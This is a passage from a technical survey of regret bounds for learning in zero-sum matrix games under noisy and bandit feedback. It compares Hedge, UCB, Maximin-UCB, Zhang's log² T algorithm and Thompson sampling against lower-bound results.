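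Better confidence bounds don't reduce this loss, because it comes from errors of typical size. In a bandit, such errors cause no loss once the best arm is clear.

Maiti and colleagues prove that any algorithm that ignores which columns the opponent has played has the √T loss, even if it receives a noisy copy of the whole table every round. The proof uses two tables whose entries differ by about 1/√T. The algorithm can't distinguish them in T rounds, so it does badly on at least one.

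Hedge, a standard method that shifts probability towards rows that have paid well, fails for a related reason. In the game

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

both rows pay 1/2 on average if the opponent plays the columns equally often, so Hedge also plays the rows equally often on average. If the opponent then raises the probability of column 1 by 1/(100√T), Hedge can't detect the change in T rounds, and it loses √T/400 in total. A row player who chose row 1 two thirds of the time, as the equilibrium prescribes, would lose nothing.

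The UCB rule for matrix games adds a confidence radius to every entry and plays the equilibrium of the resulting matrix. Maiti and colleagues show that its regret is of order √(T log T) on the game with 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, even without noise. The opponent plays near the equilibrium for the first half of the rounds. By then the entries have been sampled unequally, so their radii differ, which shifts the row player's strategy by about √(log T/T). The opponent best responds for the remaining rounds, while the row player's strategy moves back by only about T^(−3/2) per round.

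### Using the opponent's moves

Maiti and colleagues reduce the regret to log² T by reacting to each column the opponent plays. Their algorithm for full-table feedback first plays the estimated equilibrium until it has identified which actions the true equilibrium uses, which takes on the order of log T rounds. It then runs in blocks that double in length. When a block starts after t₀ rounds, the algorithm has estimated each matrix entry to within about r = √(log T/t₀). It keeps these estimates fixed during the block and, after every round, moves its strategy by a step of order r² towards the rows that do better against the column just played. The strategy always stays within order r of the estimated equilibrium.

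An opponent who favours one column for long pushes the strategy to the side that earns more than V\* against it. An opponent who alternates sends the strategy back and forth, and the gains and losses of each round trip cancel except for about r² per round. Over a block of t₀ rounds, the loss is therefore of order

$$t_0\,r^2=\log T .$$

There are about log₂T blocks, which gives log² T in total. Maiti and colleagues prove the same rate for 2×2 games when the player observes only the chosen entry and the opponent's action, with a bound of order log T/Δmin³ + log² T/Δmin².

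They tested this second algorithm for up to 100 million rounds on the diagonal game above, against three kinds of opponent. The regret of UCB and of Exp3, a bandit version of Hedge, came close to growing like √T. The second algorithm's regret grew more and more slowly relative to any fixed power of T.

### Games where one row is enough

Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, compare the learner with the best payoff that a single row can guarantee. This benchmark equals the value of the game whenever a pure equilibrium exists, and their bounds then hold for Nash regret. In games with only mixed equilibria, the benchmark is lower than the value, so low regret against it is a weaker guarantee.

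Their algorithm Maximin-UCB computes an upper bound for each cell and plays the row whose smallest upper bound is largest. After N samples of a cell, the radius is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(1/\delta)+2\ln(1+N)}{N}},\qquad\delta=\frac1T .$$

This is a normal mixture with a slightly loosened constant, and its two terms separate the sources of the logarithm. The first term comes from the small error probability, and the second from validity at every sample size. Suppose a cell's mean reward is 0.1 below the benchmark and its sample mean is accurate. For T = 10⁶, the cell's upper bound falls below the benchmark after about 7,300 samples, when the terms are 55.3 and 17.8. For T = 10¹², this takes about 12,900 samples, and the terms are 110.5 and 18.9. The second term hardly changes because the number of samples N grows only like log T. The regret is of order log T, multiplied by a sum of inverse gaps.

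Ito and colleagues still obtain log T with a different algorithm when the learner sees only its own rewards and not the opponent's actions, provided that the pure equilibrium is strict, meaning that each player would lose by switching. The result can fail when there are ties. For example, suppose a 2×2 payoff table is all zeros except for −1 in the bottom-right corner, and the opponent chooses column 2 in a fraction 1/√T of the rounds. A learner who doesn't see the columns can't reliably find out which row is safe and loses on the order of √T, whereas one who sees them can find out after the opponent has chosen column 2 only a few times.

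An earlier result, from 2025, by four of the same researchers covers self-play, in which both players use the same algorithm. If the game has a strict pure equilibrium, even the external regret is of order log T. The bound also depends more favourably on the gaps, through the sum of their inverses. Against an arbitrary opponent whose actions are hidden, the bound instead involves a product of inverse gaps, which Ito and colleagues prove is unavoidable.

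### The two logarithms in Zhang's bound

Maiti and colleagues left open whether Nash regret of order log² T is possible in larger games when the learner sees only one noisy entry per round. Zhang showed that it is in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (September 2026). For every finite matrix A, the Nash regret is at most C(A) log²(eT) against any opponent whose actions the learner observes, even if the equilibrium is not unique.

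The algorithm works in runs of planned length H. In a game with n rows and m columns, an entry seen c times gets the radius √(2ℓ/c), where

$$\ell=\ln\bigl(64\,nm\,(H+1)^4\bigr).$$

Whenever the count of an entry reaches h, 2h, 4h, and so on, with h = ⌈2ℓ²⌉, the algorithm re-estimates the game and begins a new epoch. Within an epoch, it adjusts its strategy after each observed column, much as the algorithm of Maiti and colleagues does. The opponent decides which columns the learner sees, so some estimates are far more accurate than others. The algorithm therefore scales each adjustment to the accuracy of the estimates it is based on.

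The loss in each epoch is at most a constant times ℓ. Each of the nm counts can double only about log₂H times, so the number of epochs is of order log H and the total loss is of order ℓ log H, or log² H. Runs have lengths 2, 4, 16, 256, and so on, each the square of the last. The squared logarithm of the length quadruples from one run to the next, so restarting changes only the constant in the bound.

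The union bound affects ℓ but not the number of epochs. It accounts for only one of the four powers of H in ℓ, which covers the H possible sample counts of each entry. A second power lowers the failure probability to 1/H, which limits the expected loss from failures to a constant. The other two are unnecessary, since Zhang's choice of ℓ gives a failure probability below 1/(32H³). Stitching would remove the power needed for the sample counts, and a tighter choice of constants would remove the two unnecessary ones. This would still leave ℓ at about ln H, and the epochs would still multiply it by another logarithm.

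Choosing a different error probability for each block wouldn't remove the square either. If a failure in a block of length L loses at most about L in reward, δ can be set to 1/L for that block instead of 1/T. For blocks of length 2, 4, 8, …, T, the values of log₂(1/δ) are 1, 2, 3, …, log₂T, which add up to about (log₂T)²/2.

Zhang's bound also has a log² term from a different source. The algorithm treats every entry as if its payoff were 1, the highest possible, until it has seen that entry h times. This adds at most 2nmh to the total loss. For a 2×2 game and a run of 65,536 rounds, ℓ is about 50 and h is 4,982, so the bound on this added loss is about 39,900. The most any algorithm could lose in that run is 131,072. h is this large because the required accuracy is 1/√ℓ. Zhang's argument needs the accuracy to improve without limit as H grows, but it would still work with a slower improvement,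 which could reduce the added loss to slightly above order log H.

No lower bound shows that the square is necessary. The one-column case requires log T, and Zhang proves no stronger lower bound. Maiti and colleagues list lower bounds for individual games as an open problem. They expect the difficulty to be in constructing hard alternative tables and describing how the opponent should behave.

### Thompson sampling when one learner plays both sides

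Thompson sampling draws a possible table from the posterior distribution given the data and plays as if that table were true, without using confidence bounds. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, October 2026) analysed it for normal noise of known variance σ² and games with a unique equilibrium. After sampling each entry once, one learner chooses both players' strategies from the same draw.

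They measure the cumulative duality gap, which is the sum over all rounds of what the two players could have gained in total by each switching to a best response. It grows like log T if the equilibrium is pure and like √T otherwise. For the matching game, their formula gives a leading term of about 4.5σ√T. This doesn't contradict Zhang's log² T, because good rounds can offset bad ones in Nash regret but not in the duality gap, which is never negative.

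Abe and colleagues also prove lower bounds. A duality gap of order √T is unavoidable in the worst case for fully mixed games with at least four actions per player. For a class of games with a pure equilibrium, in which each entry is a row effect plus a column effect, every uniformly efficient policy needs at least

$$2\sigma^2\left(\sum_{i}\frac1{\Delta_i}+\sum_j\frac1{\Delta_j'}\right)\ln T$$

asymptotically, where Δᵢ and Δ′ⱼ are the gaps of the inferior rows and columns. This is the Lai–Robbins bound applied to both players at once. In experiments with 100,000 observations, Thompson sampling had the smallest average gap of three methods on all six sets of games, including one with several equilibria. It depends heavily on controlling both players, though. Brendan O'Donoghue, Tor Lattimore and Ian Osband showed in 2021 that Thompson sampling can have linear regret against an opponent who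 keeps the learner from seeing the payoffs it needs to learn.

In self-play without noise, log T can disappear. If both players use optimistic Hedge, a version of Hedge that predicts the next round's payoffs, each player's regret stays below a constant times log(nm) no matter how long they play, as *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) recounts.
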